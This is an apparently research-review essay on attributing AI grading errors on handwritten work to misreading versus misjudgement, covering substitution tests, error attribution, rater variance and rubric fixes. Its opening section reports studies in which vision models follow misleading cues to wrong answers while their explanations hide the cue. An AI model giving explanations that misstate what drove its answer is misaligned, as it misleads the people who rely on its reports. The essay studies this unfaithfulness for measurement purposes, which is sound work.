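Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond What They Say*, asked models multiple-choice questions about the colours of shapes, then repeated the questions with a cue that endorsed a wrong option. The cue was either a written hint or marks on the image. In one example, Qwen2.5-VL-7B correctly answered that an eight-sided shape was purple. With either cue, it answered that the shape was red and didn't mention the cue in its explanation.

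On 50 images that the model had answered correctly without a cue, marks endorsing a wrong answer led it to choose that answer 44 times, and 40 of those explanations didn't mention the marks. The model could read the colours, and gave the wrong ones only after someone suggested an answer, but anyone classifying these errors from the output would call them misreadings.

When the researchers added a written hint to the marks, the model acknowledged a cue far more often but made slightly more errors (49 out of 50). In 35 of the 49, it mentioned only the written hint. In a test on 40 images, asking the model to describe the evidence and acknowledge any cues cut unacknowledged errors from six to none, but it still chose the endorsed wrong answer 39 times, the same as before. A grader that quotes the student's work at length may therefore be no more accurate than one that doesn't.

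These rates probably don't carry over to grading. The cues were deliberately misleading, whereas an answer key is normally right and usually agrees with what the student wrote. The models were also small, and their results differed a lot; the newer Qwen3.5-9B followed the marks on the image in only 8 of 48 cases.

A second study, *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026), tested whether a model's explanations mention the things that matter most to its answer. The study used an image editor to remove one object, such as a backpack, from each of several thousand photographs. It measured how much each removal changed the probabilities a model gave to the possible answers, and checked whether the model's explanations mentioned the object. Faithful explanations would mention an object more often when removing it had a large effect.

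Across eight models, how much removing an object changed the answer correlated only weakly with whether the explanation mentioned that object, averaging 0.20 on one set of questions and 0.13 on another. Models sometimes left out an object whose removal changed their answer a great deal, and mentioned one whose removal hardly changed it. Some of the weakness comes from errors in the method. A manual check found that about 12 percent of the edits or their descriptions were wrong, as were 8 percent of the decisions about whether an explanation mentioned the object.

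Surprisingly, the correlations were higher, at 0.30 and 0.26, when the models answered first and explained afterwards. This result doesn't support trusting a transcription more when the model wrote it before deciding on the mark.

The text that a model writes seems to influence its answer. *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) studied models trained to mix images and text in their reasoning. Altering the images hardly changed the models' answers, but altering the text changed them considerably. A transcription that a grader writes before the mark therefore probably affects the mark, even if the grader also uses information it doesn't write down.

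In *Journey Before Destination*, Uppaal, Htut and colleagues (2025) used a method close to Levine's. They divided models' reasoning into steps that describe the image and steps that draw conclusions, and had other vision models check the descriptions. Some models reached correct answers from descriptions that didn't match the image. Having the models rewrite faulty descriptions made such descriptions rarer but left the accuracy of the final answers about the same. The misdescriptions may have been harmless, like masked errors in grading, or the models may not have relied on those descriptions.

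The part of an explanation that covers the judging has the same weakness. *When to Call an Apple Red* (2026) finds that vision models, unlike people, don't follow rules they have stated themselves. A grader might write that the rubric accepts equivalent decimals and then reject −0.75.

Finding a misreading in the output is weak evidence that it caused the wrong mark. Confirming the cause requires correcting the transcription, regrading the work and checking whether the mark changes.

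### Replacing the transcription

The substitution test comes from engineering, where it helps teams decide which part of a system to improve. The machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng taught a version of it in a lecture called *Ceiling Analysis*. His example is a system that reads text in photographs by finding the text, dividing it into characters and recognising each character. Ng supposes that the system gets 72 percent of characters right. An engineer then marks the location of the text by hand in every test image and runs the other two steps as usual, and accuracy rises to 89 percent. Also correcting the division into characters raises it to 90 percent, and correcting the recognition as well raises it to 100 percent.

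The figures of 17, 1 and 10 points are the most the team could gain by perfecting each step once the earlier steps were perfect. Ng made up these numbers, but he also tells a true story of two engineers who spent about 18 months improving how a vision system removed the background from images, and their work made little difference to the finished application.

*Machine Learning Yearning* (Ng, 2022) shows how to assign individual errors to a stage. In its example, a system that looks for Siamese cats first crops a photograph to the cat, then classifies the breed. For each wrong answer, the engineer crops the image correctly by hand and runs the classifier again. If the answer is now right, the engineer assigns the error to the cropping step, and otherwise to the classifier.

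Ng's procedure always assigns an error to a stage, but the choice is partly a convention. Suppose the system crops a cat badly and the classifier fails to recognise it, although a skilled person could have done so from the same crop. The procedure assigns the error to the cropping because a better crop would have fixed it, but a better classifier would have fixed it too. A similar case arises in grading when the transcript drops the minus sign from a final answer, even though the working above it clearly leads to a negative number.

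A worked example shows how much the convention can matter. A two-stage grader makes 1,000 decisions on rubric items and gets 80 of them wrong:

- In 53, the only fault is a misreading.
- In 23, the only fault is a misjudgement.
- In 4, there are both faults, and repairing just one would leave the mark wrong.

In 3 more items, both stages make an error but the mark is still correct. For example, a student writes x = −0.75 and the reading stage drops the minus sign. The judging stage also drops the minus sign when it converts the answer key's −3/4 to a decimal, so the two answers match and the student gets the mark.

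Correcting the transcriptions first would fix the 53 pure misreadings but not the 23 misjudgements or the 4 double faults, and it would introduce errors in the 3 items where the faults had cancelled. That would leave 30 errors, down from 80, so reading seems to account for 50 and judging for 30. Correcting the judging first would leave 60 errors: the 53 misreadings, the 4 double faults and the same 3 items. On this count, judging accounts for only 20 errors and reading for 60.

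The Shapley average takes the mean of each stage's contribution over both orders of repair, since neither order is more correct. It assigns 55 errors to reading and 25 to judging. This is a fair way to split the disputed errors, but it adds no information about how they happened.

| Method | Errors assigned to reading | Share of the 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the reading first, compare totals | 50 | 62.5% |
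| Ng's procedure for individual errors | 53 | 66% |
| Shapley average | 55 | 69% |
| Label each error by hand, double faults counted as reading | 57 | 71% |
| Correct the judging first, compare totals | 60 | 75% |

Ng's two methods give different answers because the procedure for individual errors starts from the wrong marks, so it misses the three items where the faults cancelled. Levine and colleagues' method also misses such items. Their two shares add up to 100 percent for every question and model, so they apparently gave each error one label and put any double faults in one category or the other.

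Reading is the larger source of error in every row of the table. In a closer case, the larger source could depend on which stage is corrected first. If 30 errors came from reading alone, 30 from judging alone and 20 from both, correcting the reading first would assign 30 to reading and 50 to judging. Correcting the judging first would reverse those numbers.

Faults can also cancel each other out. Llama, for example, marked the Indonesian mathematics tests much less accurately from correct transcriptions. Nushi, Kamar and colleagues found cancelling faults in a system that captioned photographs (*On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, 2016). A detector listed the objects and activities in the photograph, a language model generated 500 possible captions from that list alone, and a reranker chose the best one. Crowdworkers corrected the output of each component for 1,000 photographs, and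 others rated the resulting captions.

Before any corrections, 57.8 percent of the captions were satisfactory. When workers corrected one component at a time, this rose to 68.0 percent for the detector, 59.3 percent for the language model and 73.6 percent for the reranker. The designers had expected the detector to matter most. The three gains add up to 27.5 points, but correcting all three components together gained 29.1 points, because some captions needed more than one repair.

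Some repairs made captions worse. In a photograph of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the detector wrongly listed a computer. When the computer was removed from the list, the language model assigned such a low probability to a bear in glasses that it produced a caption about a person instead. Correcting the activities listed for every photograph lowered the share of satisfactory captions from 57.8 to 57.1 percent. Nushi and colleagues call components like these entangled, because the quality of one depends on the faults of another. They recommend testing repairs together as well as one at a time.

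Researchers can test the repairs to a two-stage grader in both orders. Sun and colleagues corrected the reading. To correct the judging, a researcher could give the machine's transcriptions to an expert who can't see the pages. Ng suggests a similar comparison, in which a person gets only the information the component received. If an expert marks well from the pages but badly from even accurate transcriptions, the transcriptions lack something the marker needs, and the design has to change.

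Nushi and colleagues state that their method requires the system to consist of modules with clearly defined inputs and outputs, and requires that people be able to understand what passes between the modules. A one-call grader that writes out the student's work meets the second requirement but not the first.

If a researcher adds a correct transcription to a one-call grader's prompt, the model still has the image and may use it instead, as in Lucy and colleagues' test with teachers' descriptions. Removing the image would prevent this, but the researcher would then be testing a different grader.

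### Running the same model in two stages

Another approach is to split the one-call grader into two calls to the same model. The first transcribes the page, and the second judges the transcription without the image. If the marks improve, the original errors may have come from reading, but the improvement alone doesn't prove it.

Nath, Bathina and colleagues (2025) ran this comparison on nine models in *Can Vision-Language Models Evaluate Handwritten Math?*, using their own FERMAT collection. They started with 609 school maths problems and their correct solutions. GPT-4o altered the solutions, mostly by adding typical student mistakes, and 43 people copied the results by hand and photographed them. Of the 2,244 solutions, 340 had only superficial changes, such as a renamed variable, and were still correct.

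The models had to detect whether a solution contained a mistake, locate it, and write a corrected solution. They had no rubric and gave no marks, so FERMAT tests only part of what a grader does. GPT-4o was used to check whether the models had located and corrected the mistakes, and its results matched human judgments on 94 percent of a sample. The table gives, for six of the models, the share of solutions each handled correctly.

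| Model | Locating, from image | Locating, transcription first | Correcting, from image | Correcting, transcription first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 43% | 56% | 76% | 77% |
| GPT-4o | 45% | 50% | 66% | 71% |
| GPT-4o mini | 44% | 45% | 56% | 58% |
| Llama 3.2 (90B) | 18% | 41% | 25% | 57% |
| Pixtral (124B) | 24% | 40% | 46% | 56% |
| Phi-3.5 Vision | 6% | 9% | 15% | 12% |

These models date from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. On the simplest task, detecting whether there was a mistake, none scored above 67 percent on a measure where guessing gives 50.

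All nine models located mistakes more accurately when they transcribed the page first. But this doesn't mean that their original errors came from misreading it. The same model did the transcribing, and its second call received only the transcription, so a symbol it couldn't read would usually stay wrong. Llama's large improvement suggests that it could read many of the pages well enough but had trouble reasoning about work presented as an image. Nath and colleagues interpret the result similarly. They also describe the gains for the strongest models as marginal, but Gemini 1.5 Pro's 13-point gain in locating mistakes is larger than that word suggests.

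Locating mistakes is a better guide to how well a model read the student's work than writing a corrected solution, because a model can solve the question itself without relying much on what the student did. Over-correction also matters more here, and GPT-4o's tendency to over-correct on this collection may be one reason it gained less than Gemini 1.5 Pro.

The test relies on the doubtful assumption that a model reads a page the same way whether or not it is also judging it. Sun and colleagues told some of their transcribing models not to solve the problem and to copy every mistake exactly as written. A one-call grader can't follow the first instruction very strictly, because it has to work out whether the student is right, and it usually has the answer key as well. If an error disappears in the two-stage run, the marks don't show whether the model read the page better without the key or judged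 the work better as text.

Dividing a task can also create errors. Nath and colleagues had the models detect a mistake, then locate it, then correct it, with each step depending on the one before. Gemini 1.5 Pro's score fell from 76 percent when correcting mistakes directly to 50 percent with the three steps, and GPT-4o's fell from 66 to 45. The stronger models reported mistakes conservatively, so many flawed solutions never got past the first step. A similar loss could occur between reading and judging. That would fit the earlier findings, cited by Levine and colleagues, that favour one call, although the FERMAT result for locating mistakes was the opposite. Comparing the two designs helps in choosing between them, but it doesn't show how many of the one-call design's errors come from reading and how many from judging.

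### Showing the model the same work in print

The last test gives the same grader a clean, typed copy of the student's work. If the mark changes, poor legibility is the likely cause of the original error. The test suits one-call graders because they can take a typed page as easily as a handwritten one.

Nath and colleagues gave models the FERMAT solutions as printed images and as plain text, and measured how well the models located the mistakes. On average, the models improved only slightly with printed images and most with plain text. This seems to be better evidence that the models have trouble with images than that they have trouble with handwriting, though Nath and colleagues take it as evidence of the latter. If illegible handwriting had caused most of the models' errors, printed images should have removed most of them and left little for plain text to improve.

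The plain-text condition is also a substitution test, since it used the exact text that people had copied out by hand. Comparing it with the two-stage run, in which the model judged its own transcription, would isolate reading errors better than comparing it with the image condition. The model judges text in both the plain-text condition and the two-stage run, and only the accuracy of that text differs.

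Typed versions were easy to produce for FERMAT because every solution began as typed text. With a real script, someone has to decide what each mark means before typing it, and that decision is part of the reading stage. Typing can also lose crossed-out lines, arrows and the position of the work on the page. Redrawing the page neatly, as Lucy and colleagues did, keeps more of these details but takes longer.

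The test also assumes that neatness affects only how well a model reads the work. If typed text also changes how the model judges an answer, as it seems to with human raters, the typed version could get a better mark because it was judged more generously. The analyst would then wrongly count the original error as a misreading.

Models can also misread clear print. When Lee and colleagues altered words on printed pages, some models also made more errors on the words left unchanged. The error rate on those words rose to 7.3 times its level on clean pages for Qwen3-VL-4B, and to between 1.2 and 2.7 times for two traditional text recognisers. A student's mistake might cause a model to misread correct work nearby, even on a neat page. An error that disappears when the work is presented in print was therefore probably a reading error, but one that remains could have come from either stage.

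## How much of the error is disagreement among human markers

These tests count every difference from the reference mark as an error, so some of the errors that remain after them may not be caused by the grader. A rubric may allow two defensible marks, a line may be illegible to everyone, or the person who set the reference mark may have made a mistake.

Dividing errors into transcription errors and rubric errors leaves no separate category for these cases, so they are counted as one or the other. If the reference mark is wrong, a grader that marks correctly will still disagree with it when given a correct transcription, and a substitution test counts that disagreement as a rubric error. When researchers label errors by hand, they may instead count a case as a transcription error because a human marker and a model guessed differently at a blurred line.

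### The graduate marker in the circuit study

Sun and colleagues measured how often a person's marks differ from the experts' reference marks. A graduate student who had taken the circuit course and worked as its teaching assistant marked the same 513 solutions from the handwritten pages. The table shows how many times each marker disagreed with the experts.

| Marker | Any mistake | Kinds of mistake | Exact points |
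|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate, from the pages | 84 | 90 | 96 |
| GPT-5.1, from the reference transcriptions | 54 | 111 | 131 |

The graduate matched the experts' exact points on 81.29 percent of solutions and GPT-5.1 on 74.46 percent. A person who knew the course and could see the page still differed from the experts on nearly one solution in five. The graduate's 96 disagreements can't simply be subtracted from GPT-5.1's 131, because the two may have differed from the experts on different solutions. The overlap could be anything from none to 96. The most interesting solutions would be those where the graduate and GPT-5.1 gave the same mark and the experts gave another.

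A rough calculation shows how many of the 131 disagreements could come from errors in the experts' reference marks. Suppose the experts were no more reliable than the graduate, the markers' mistakes were unrelated, and no two markers gave a solution the same wrong mark. The experts and the graduate would then each be right on about 90 percent of solutions, since 0.90 × 0.90 gives the observed 81 percent agreement. GPT-5.1 would be right on about 83 percent, and in about 42 of its 131 disagreements it would be right and the experts wrong. That number would be zero if the experts never erred, and it is probably well below 42 because they were doctoral students who verified their marks, though Sun and colleagues acknowledge some subjectivity in both the marks and the rubrics. Removing all 42 would still leave 89 disagreements that correct reading didn't fix.

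GPT-5.1 was better at noticing that a solution contained a mistake, and the graduate was better at deciding how many points to deduct, so the comparison doesn't show that the graduate was the better marker overall. When the graduate and the experts both found a mistake, they deducted different amounts on only 12 solutions, compared with 77 for GPT-5.1 and the experts. Most of the graduate's disagreements with the experts were about whether there was a mistake, which Sun and colleagues suggest may reflect leniency. If the graduate missed or forgave a mistake in all 84 of those cases, the graduate deducted points on only 59 of the 143 flawed solutions.

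Two things may explain why the graduate agreed more closely with the experts on deductions. The rubric seems to attach a set deduction to each listed mistake, so two people who spot the same mistake will usually deduct the same amount. The marks may also not be independent. Sun and colleagues collected grading reports during the course and call their reference grades "expert-verified". If the experts checked existing marks instead of marking afresh, 81 percent overstates how often two people marking independently would agree.

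The graduate also worked from the handwriting, while GPT-5.1 worked from transcriptions that experts had corrected, so some of the 96 disagreements may be due to the graduate misreading the handwriting. And because there was only one graduate, the comparison can't show how much graduates differ from one another.

### Dividing the variance in scores

Generalizability theory, which Cronbach, Gleser, Nanda and Rajaratnam set out at length in 1972, is a way to measure how much markers differ. It splits the variance in a set of scores into parts due to students, tasks, markers and the interactions between them. Brennan (1992), in *Generalizability Theory*, illustrates it with an invented writing test in which every student answers every task and every marker scores every answer.

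| Source of variance | One task, one marker | Average over three tasks, two markers |
|---|---|---|
| Students differ in ability | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Tasks differ in difficulty | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Markers differ in strictness | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Students do better on some tasks than others | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Markers rank students differently | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Markers differ over which tasks are hard | 0.00 | 0.00 |
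| Everything else | 0.12 | 0.02 |

Averaging divides each component by the number of tasks, the number of markers, or both, depending on which it involves. For ranking students, the error is the sum of the components that affect students differently, 0.05 + 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.09. The generalizability coefficient, which is the share of variance that reflects real differences between students, is then 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.09), or 0.74. For comparing students with a fixed pass mark, the error also includes differences in task difficulty and marker strictness, which raise it to 0.12 and lower the coefficient to 0.68.

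Real markers can contribute even less variance than Brennan's invented ones. In a Californian science assessment that he analyses in *Performance Assessments From the Perspective of Generalizability Theory* (2000), three raters scored five practical tasks from 0 to 4. Differences in the raters' strictness and in how they ranked students and tasks accounted for less than 1 percent of the variance, while students' uneven performance across tasks accounted for almost half. Brennan thinks this was due to clear rubrics and good training, and warns against expecting the same everywhere. Studies from 1912 and 1913 found that teachers' grades for geometry answers and essays varied widely.

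Markers can disagree often even when marker variance is low. Under the strictest standard in the circuit study, two markers who differ by 0.01 points count as disagreeing, but a gap that small adds almost nothing to the variance.

Neither of Brennan's examples treats transcription as a separate source of variation, and the design determines where transcription error is counted. If a two-stage grader makes a new transcription before every mark, variation in reading is counted under "everything else". If it transcribes each answer once and several models mark that text, a misreading lowers all their marks together, which makes it look as if the student did badly on that task. If the system misreads a student's handwriting on every task, the lost marks will look like low ability.

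To estimate the transcription component, a researcher would have to transcribe each answer more than once and mark each transcription more than once. Suppose a grader's marks for the same answer have a variance of 0.12 when every mark uses a new transcription. If marks based on the same transcription have a variance of 0.07, the other 0.05 comes from differences between transcriptions. Averaging ten marks would then reduce the variance to 0.057 (0.05 + 0.007) if they all used one transcription, and to 0.012 if each used a new one.

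Repeating the transcription with the same model reveals only the misreadings that change from one run to the next. To find those that recur every time, the researcher needs several different readers, preferably including people. If three markers each marked the transcriptions from three readers, every answer would receive nine marks. Each marker would also have to mark each transcription twice to separate real interactions from chance variation. Even then, a misreading shared by all the readers would look like what the student wrote.

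Sun and colleagues' experiment uses part of this design. They had seven transcriptions of each answer, but GPT-5.1 marked each transcription only once, so differences between transcriptions are mixed with its variation from run to run. This design can't be used with a one-call grader, because each new call repeats both the reading and the judging.

Song, Lee and Jiao (2025) applied generalizability theory to AI markers in *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, comparing two human raters with seven older AI models on 120 answers to Advanced Placement Chinese writing tasks. The human raters were more reliable overall, and combining human and AI scores improved reliability. Students type their answers in that exam, so the study did not cover errors from misread handwriting.

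### Perception and strictness

Variance components describe a group of markers. Rater models estimate how individual markers behave. In *The Hierarchical Rater Model for Rated Test Items*, Patz, Junker and colleagues (2002) separate the score an answer deserves from the score a marker gives it. The student's ability affects the deserved score, which nobody observes directly, and each marker then reports it with some error:

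> P(marker gives k | answer deserves ξ) ∝ exp(−[k − (ξ + φ)]² / 2ψ²)

Here φ is the marker's leniency, which is negative for a strict marker, and ψ is how widely the marker's scores scatter. If an answer deserves 3 on a scale from 0 to 4, a marker with φ = −0.4 and ψ = 0.5 will give it 3 about 59 percent of the time and 2 about 39 percent.

DeCarlo (2010), in *Studies of a Latent Class Signal Detection Model for Constructed Response Scoring*, replaces the part of the model that describes the marker with one from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people detect faint signals. The marker forms an impression of the answer's quality, then compares it with a set of thresholds:

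> P(score ≤ k | answer deserves η) = F(c_k − dη)

F is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The thresholds c_k describe the marker's strictness, and d describes how well the marker distinguishes one level of quality from the next.

Perception in this model includes much more than making out the handwriting, so it only partly resembles the reading side of the division between reading and judging. A human marker who reads every symbol correctly but misunderstands the argument also forms an inaccurate impression of the answer's quality.

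It is also hard to tell from ratings alone whether a marker's impressions are noisy or the marker's threshold moves about. Suppose a marker gives credit when the impression exceeds the threshold, and both vary independently around their usual values, s and c. If the variation follows a normal distribution, then

> P(credit) = Φ((s − c) / √(σ²_perception + σ²_threshold))

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. Only the sum of the two variances affects the ratings. A marker with a perception noise of 3 and a threshold noise of 4 has a total of √(9 + 16) = 5. A marker with a perception noise of 5 and a perfectly steady threshold has the same total, and the two give credit equally often at every level of quality. In DeCarlo's model, either kind of noise lowers d.

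More information can separate drift in a marker's threshold from noise in perception. If the threshold drifts during a sitting, answers marked around the same time should all receive unusually high or all unusually low scores. Giving the marker typed copies should reduce the noise in perception, provided that typing doesn't also change the marker's severity. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) notes that rater models typically hold a marker's severity constant across the people rated and assume that it doesn't depend on the order of rating. A marker who is harsher on untidy scripts breaks the first of these assumptions.

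### How handwriting affects human markers

There is good evidence that human markers respond to presentation. *Will They Think Less of My Handwritten Essay* (Powers, Fowles and colleagues, 1994) used essays by 32 prospective teachers, who had each written one by hand and one on a computer. Typists then typed the handwritten essays and copyists wrote out the computer-written ones by hand, keeping the mistakes. Education Week (1994) reported that readers who didn't know the study's purpose scored the typed copies significantly lower than the handwritten originals, and the handwritten copies slightly higher than the printed originals.

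Graham and colleagues calculated that typed copies in this study scored 0.50 of a standard deviation lower than handwritten ones. Across seven comparisons, they found that typed copies always scored lower, by an average of 0.48 (95 percent confidence interval 0.32 to 0.64). They also found the 0.76 gap between neat and messy handwriting, so markers preferred handwriting to type even though they preferred neat handwriting to messy.

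In the main experiment of Russell and Tao's *Effects of Handwriting and Computer-Print on Composition Scores* (2004), eighth-grade essays scored an average of 16.1 out of 20 in handwriting and 13.9 in single-spaced print. One reason may be that print makes mistakes easier to see. Russell and Tao also asked two readers to mark the errors in 30 eighth-grade answers, each seeing half of them in handwriting and half in print. The readers found an average of 8.2 spelling errors per answer in print and 4.7 in handwriting, so the human markers were making reading errors that favoured the student.

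Russell and Tao's study also includes a small example of over-correction by humans. Their team checked each typed copy against the original twice. A third check of ten copies found three remaining errors in 3,524 words, and two of those errors were student misspellings that the typist had corrected.

Handwriting also makes markers agree less. *Does typing or handwriting exam responses make any difference* (Lestari, 2024), a review of 47 studies, describes one in which markers gave exactly the same score to 64.3 percent of handwritten essays and 78.6 percent of transcribed ones. Disagreement fell by about 40 percent, from 35.7 to 21.4 percent. The comparison resembles a substitution test on people, but part of the gain in agreement may come from mistakes being easier to see in print.

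These effects are too inconsistent to correct by adding a fixed amount to everyone's mark. Lestari cites a study in which the advantage of handwriting over print was larger for poorly legible essays, and two in which presentation made no meaningful difference. Markers also differ in how they respond to legibility. In one experiment that Graham and colleagues describe, it influenced markers with neat handwriting but not those with messy handwriting.

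Training markers may reduce the bias. In another study, Russell and Tao taught markers about it, and the gap between handwriting and print shrank to 0.03 of a standard deviation. Graham and colleagues describe the results of Powers and colleagues as similar, but in an earlier report on that experiment, Farnum, Fowles and colleagues (1992) put the reduction at only about 25 percent. They considered the remaining effect small and unlikely to change who became certified to teach.

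This matters when people mark from the page and an AI grader marks from a transcription. If the same people would have given lower marks to typed copies, the grader would seem too harsh even if it judged typed text exactly as they do, and a substitution test would count the difference as misjudgement.

### What a fair reference requires

At least two people should mark each script without seeing each other's marks or the AI's. They should work from the same image as the AI, because the original script may show details that the camera lost. Marking on a screen shouldn't distort the scores, as Powers and Farnum (1997), in *Effects of Mode of Presentation on Essay Scores*, found no difference between essays on screen and on paper. To help separate transcription errors from rubric errors, the markers should also write down how they read any doubtful symbol before deciding on a mark.

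Song, LeBeau and Lee (2022) found that double marking improves estimates of students' proficiency when markers differ. It is also easier to estimate how each marker behaves when every marker marks every script. Zhou tested this on simulated data in *Studies of Extensions of HRM-SDT for Constructed Responses*. A signal detection model recovered the markers' true characteristics very well when they all marked every script, and reasonably well when each marked only some. Researchers should publish the two original marks as well as the agreed one, because the agreed mark alone doesn't show how often markers differed.

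When the markers disagree, a third person should decide without knowing who gave which mark. The reason for the disagreement matters as much as the decision, because if the rubric was ambiguous, someone should clarify it and re-mark all the affected answers. The Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* recommends rubrics that state explicitly what a response must contain.

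The third person should also check a random sample of the answers on which everyone agreed. If researchers re-examine only the marks on which the AI and the human marker disagree, as AlGhamdi did with the computer graphics exam, any correction in the AI's favour raises its measured accuracy, while mistakes that both made go unnoticed.

Finally, the reference needs a category for "cannot be determined from the image". If two careful readers can't tell whether a mark before 0.75 is a minus sign or a smudge, there is no correct transcription to compare with the grader's. Sun and colleagues used a similar category in an automatic system meant to catch misreadings. When the system couldn't distinguish a misreading from a student's mistake, it labelled the passage "uncertain" and sent the solution to a teaching assistant, which happened with 3 to 4 percent of solutions. A person looking at the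 same image may be just as uncertain and should be able to record that instead of guessing.

Excluding these cases can change which stage seems to cause more errors. Suppose a study finds 100 disagreements and labels 55 as misreadings and 45 as misjudgements. On review, 20 of the misreadings involve writing that nobody can read with certainty, and 5 of the misjudgements are the human marker's mistakes. That leaves 35 misreadings and 40 misjudgements.

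## Whether the remedy depends on the stage

Separating misreadings from misjudgements should help an instructor decide what to fix, since misreadings call for clearer images and misjudgements call for clearer rubrics. This is a sensible starting point, but researchers have measured the effects of few of these repairs on handwritten work, and a repair to one stage can make up for faults in the other.

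### Clearer images and checked transcriptions

A sharper photograph makes handwriting less ambiguous. Levine and colleagues saw much better transcriptions from clear photographs, but they didn't compare clear and unclear photographs of the same pages. Students who take careful photographs may also write more neatly, which could explain some of the difference. Levine and colleagues have since let students who write on a tablet upload screenshots instead of photographing the screen, and they are considering different cameras for exams. They had no results from either change when they published.

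Another option is to reject bad images. Software can turn a sideways page upright later, but it can't reliably recover a minus sign lost to blur, so a check for blur has to happen while the student still has the paper. The check takes up exam time, especially for students with the worst phones. Levine and colleagues considered penalising rotated images but thought this might be impractical in high-stakes exams. Letting the model rotate the image itself would avoid this problem but require more computation.

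They also suggest showing students a preview of the transcription. Students know what they wrote, so they can readily notice a missing minus sign. However, they have no reason to report a misreading that raises their mark, and a student who wrote 0.75 could claim to have written −0.75, so someone would have to settle disputes from the image. During an exam, a preview will also show the student the right answer if the model over-corrects. The model that writes the preview should therefore not have the answer key, although models sometimes over-correct without one.

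### Clearer rubrics

A more specific rubric leaves the model less to decide. AlGhamdi describes a study by Morjaria and colleagues in which ChatGPT-4 marked 60 short answers by medical students. It gave 0.37 to 0.47 points more than human markers on a five-point scale when it had no rubric written for the question, but the difference disappeared when it had one. Across the prompts tested, the model and a human still differed by at least a point in 65 to 80 percent of comparisons, so correcting the average left many individual marks different from a human's. AlGhamdi also cites a study of handwritten Turkish answers in which ChatGPT-4o agreed poorly with human markers when it had no criteria and well when it had standardised ones.

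Changing a rubric can also create errors. Suppose an instructor adds a rule to ignore a wrong sign in the final answer if the working supports the right one, much as Yu and colleagues did for boxed answers. This change to the judging stage compensates for a misreading by restoring the mark to a student whose minus sign the model missed, but it also gives the mark to a student who forgot to write the minus sign.

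*RubricWorld* (2026) describes a system that edits rubrics automatically and tracks this trade-off. It grades the same answers under the old and new rubrics, counts how many decisions each edit corrects and how many it spoils, and uses separate answers to decide whether to keep the edit. An instructor could do the same by hand. An edit that corrects ten decisions and spoils eight would slightly improve overall accuracy, but it would introduce errors into eight students' marks.

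*Confusion-Aware Rubric Optimization for LLM-based Automated Grading* (2026) warns that adding a rule for every error often produces bloated or contradictory prompts. Its method gives priority to rules for the most common errors and adds tie-breakers for when two rules lead to different scores. Automatic refinement also doesn't help every model. In *Automated Refinement of Essay Scoring Rubrics for Language Models via Reflect-and-Revise* (2025), it improved grading by four of five models on one set of essays but only two of five on another.

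Explicit rules about equivalent answers should stop a grader from rejecting −0.75 because the key has −3/4. Sun and colleagues told GPT-5.1 to accept 3.33, 3.3 and 10/3 as the same answer, along with convertible units and any valid method. They didn't test the grader without these rules, so the rules' effect is unknown. A model can also misapply a rule. GPT-5.1 rejected some valid negated vectors that Levine and colleagues' rubric accepted. A short program could compare numerical answers more reliably, but it would still depend on the model having read them correctly.

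Worked marking examples show the model how a person applied the rubric to similar answers. Levine and colleagues cite an earlier study in which models marked induction proofs well when they had a rubric and similar graded answers. Someone has to mark the examples first, and Levine and colleagues couldn't reuse old ones because their software gave students different numbers. An unusually good or bad example might also bias the marking. When Donaldson and colleagues had models mark three solutions to a problem together, the quality of the first affected the standard they applied to the others.

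### The regrading trial

Sun and colleagues tested a remedy for misreadings. Experts studied the errors they had corrected in the 513 transcriptions from the main experiment and wrote rules for spotting similar ones. The trial used 18 other students' 821 solutions to the same 62 problems. Either Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5.1 transcribed the work, and GPT-5.1 marked it.

Whenever a solution lost marks, GPT-5.1 rechecked the transcription and labelled each suspicious passage as a misreading, a student's mistake or uncertain. Under the experts' rules, one wrong line in otherwise consistent working was probably a misreading. For example, if 4 V appeared once and the surrounding lines used 9 V, the 4 was probably a misread 9. A mistake that carried through to later lines was probably the student's.

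Solutions with an uncertain passage went to the course's doctoral teaching assistant. GPT-5.1 regraded the rest, with instructions to ignore anything labelled as a misreading. The table shows the agreement with the experts that Sun and colleagues report.

| | Gemini 2.5 Pro reading, before | After | GPT-5.1 reading, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any mistake | 85.02% | 86.48% | 82.34% | 86.60% |
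| Kinds of mistake | 74.91% | 77.34% | 72.23% | 78.93% |
| Exact points | 69.91% | 74.42% | 66.87% | 75.76% |
| Regraded by GPT-5.1 | – | 20.6% | – | 25.1% |
| Regraded by a person | – | 3.3% | – | 4.4% |

At the strictest level, regrading produced a net gain of 37 solutions when Gemini 2.5 Pro read the handwriting and 73 when GPT-5.1 did. The gain was about twice as large with GPT-5.1, the weaker reader, as we would expect if regrading mainly fixed misreadings.

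Some of the gain came from the teaching assistant, who regraded about 27 solutions in the first case and 36 in the second. Even if all of those marks changed from wrong to right, GPT-5.1's own regrading must have added at least 10 and 37 correct marks, respectively. But Sun and colleagues didn't have GPT-5.1 reconsider its deductions without the labels. Reconsidering them might also have corrected some misjudgements, so the trial doesn't show how much of the improvement came from identifying misreadings.

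Little work was needed once the rules were written, but writing them required experts to correct hundreds of transcriptions. The trial reused the same problems, so the rules might work less well on a new course.

The trial's largest gap is that it rechecked only solutions that had lost marks. Sun and colleagues chose this because misreadings mostly cause undeserved deductions and because most solutions lose nothing, so few need rechecking. But their figures imply a lot of undeserved credit. If "correct" again means that the experts deducted nothing, 231 of the 821 solutions were flawed. When Gemini 2.5 Pro read the handwriting, GPT-5.1 deducted marks on about 196 solutions, and its judgment of whether there was any mistake differed from the experts' on 123. About 79 flawed solutions must therefore have received full marks, and about 44 correct ones must have lost some.

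Nobody rechecked those 79. After regrading, 111 disagreements of this kind remained, so undeserved full marks made up at least about 70 percent of them. With GPT-5.1 reading, the same calculation gives 67 out of 110. Some of these cases may be over-corrections, and others mistakes that GPT-5.1 read accurately but overlooked. An instructor could find out by checking a random sample of the solutions with full marks. With Gemini 2.5 Pro reading, a sample of 50 would contain about six flawed solutions.

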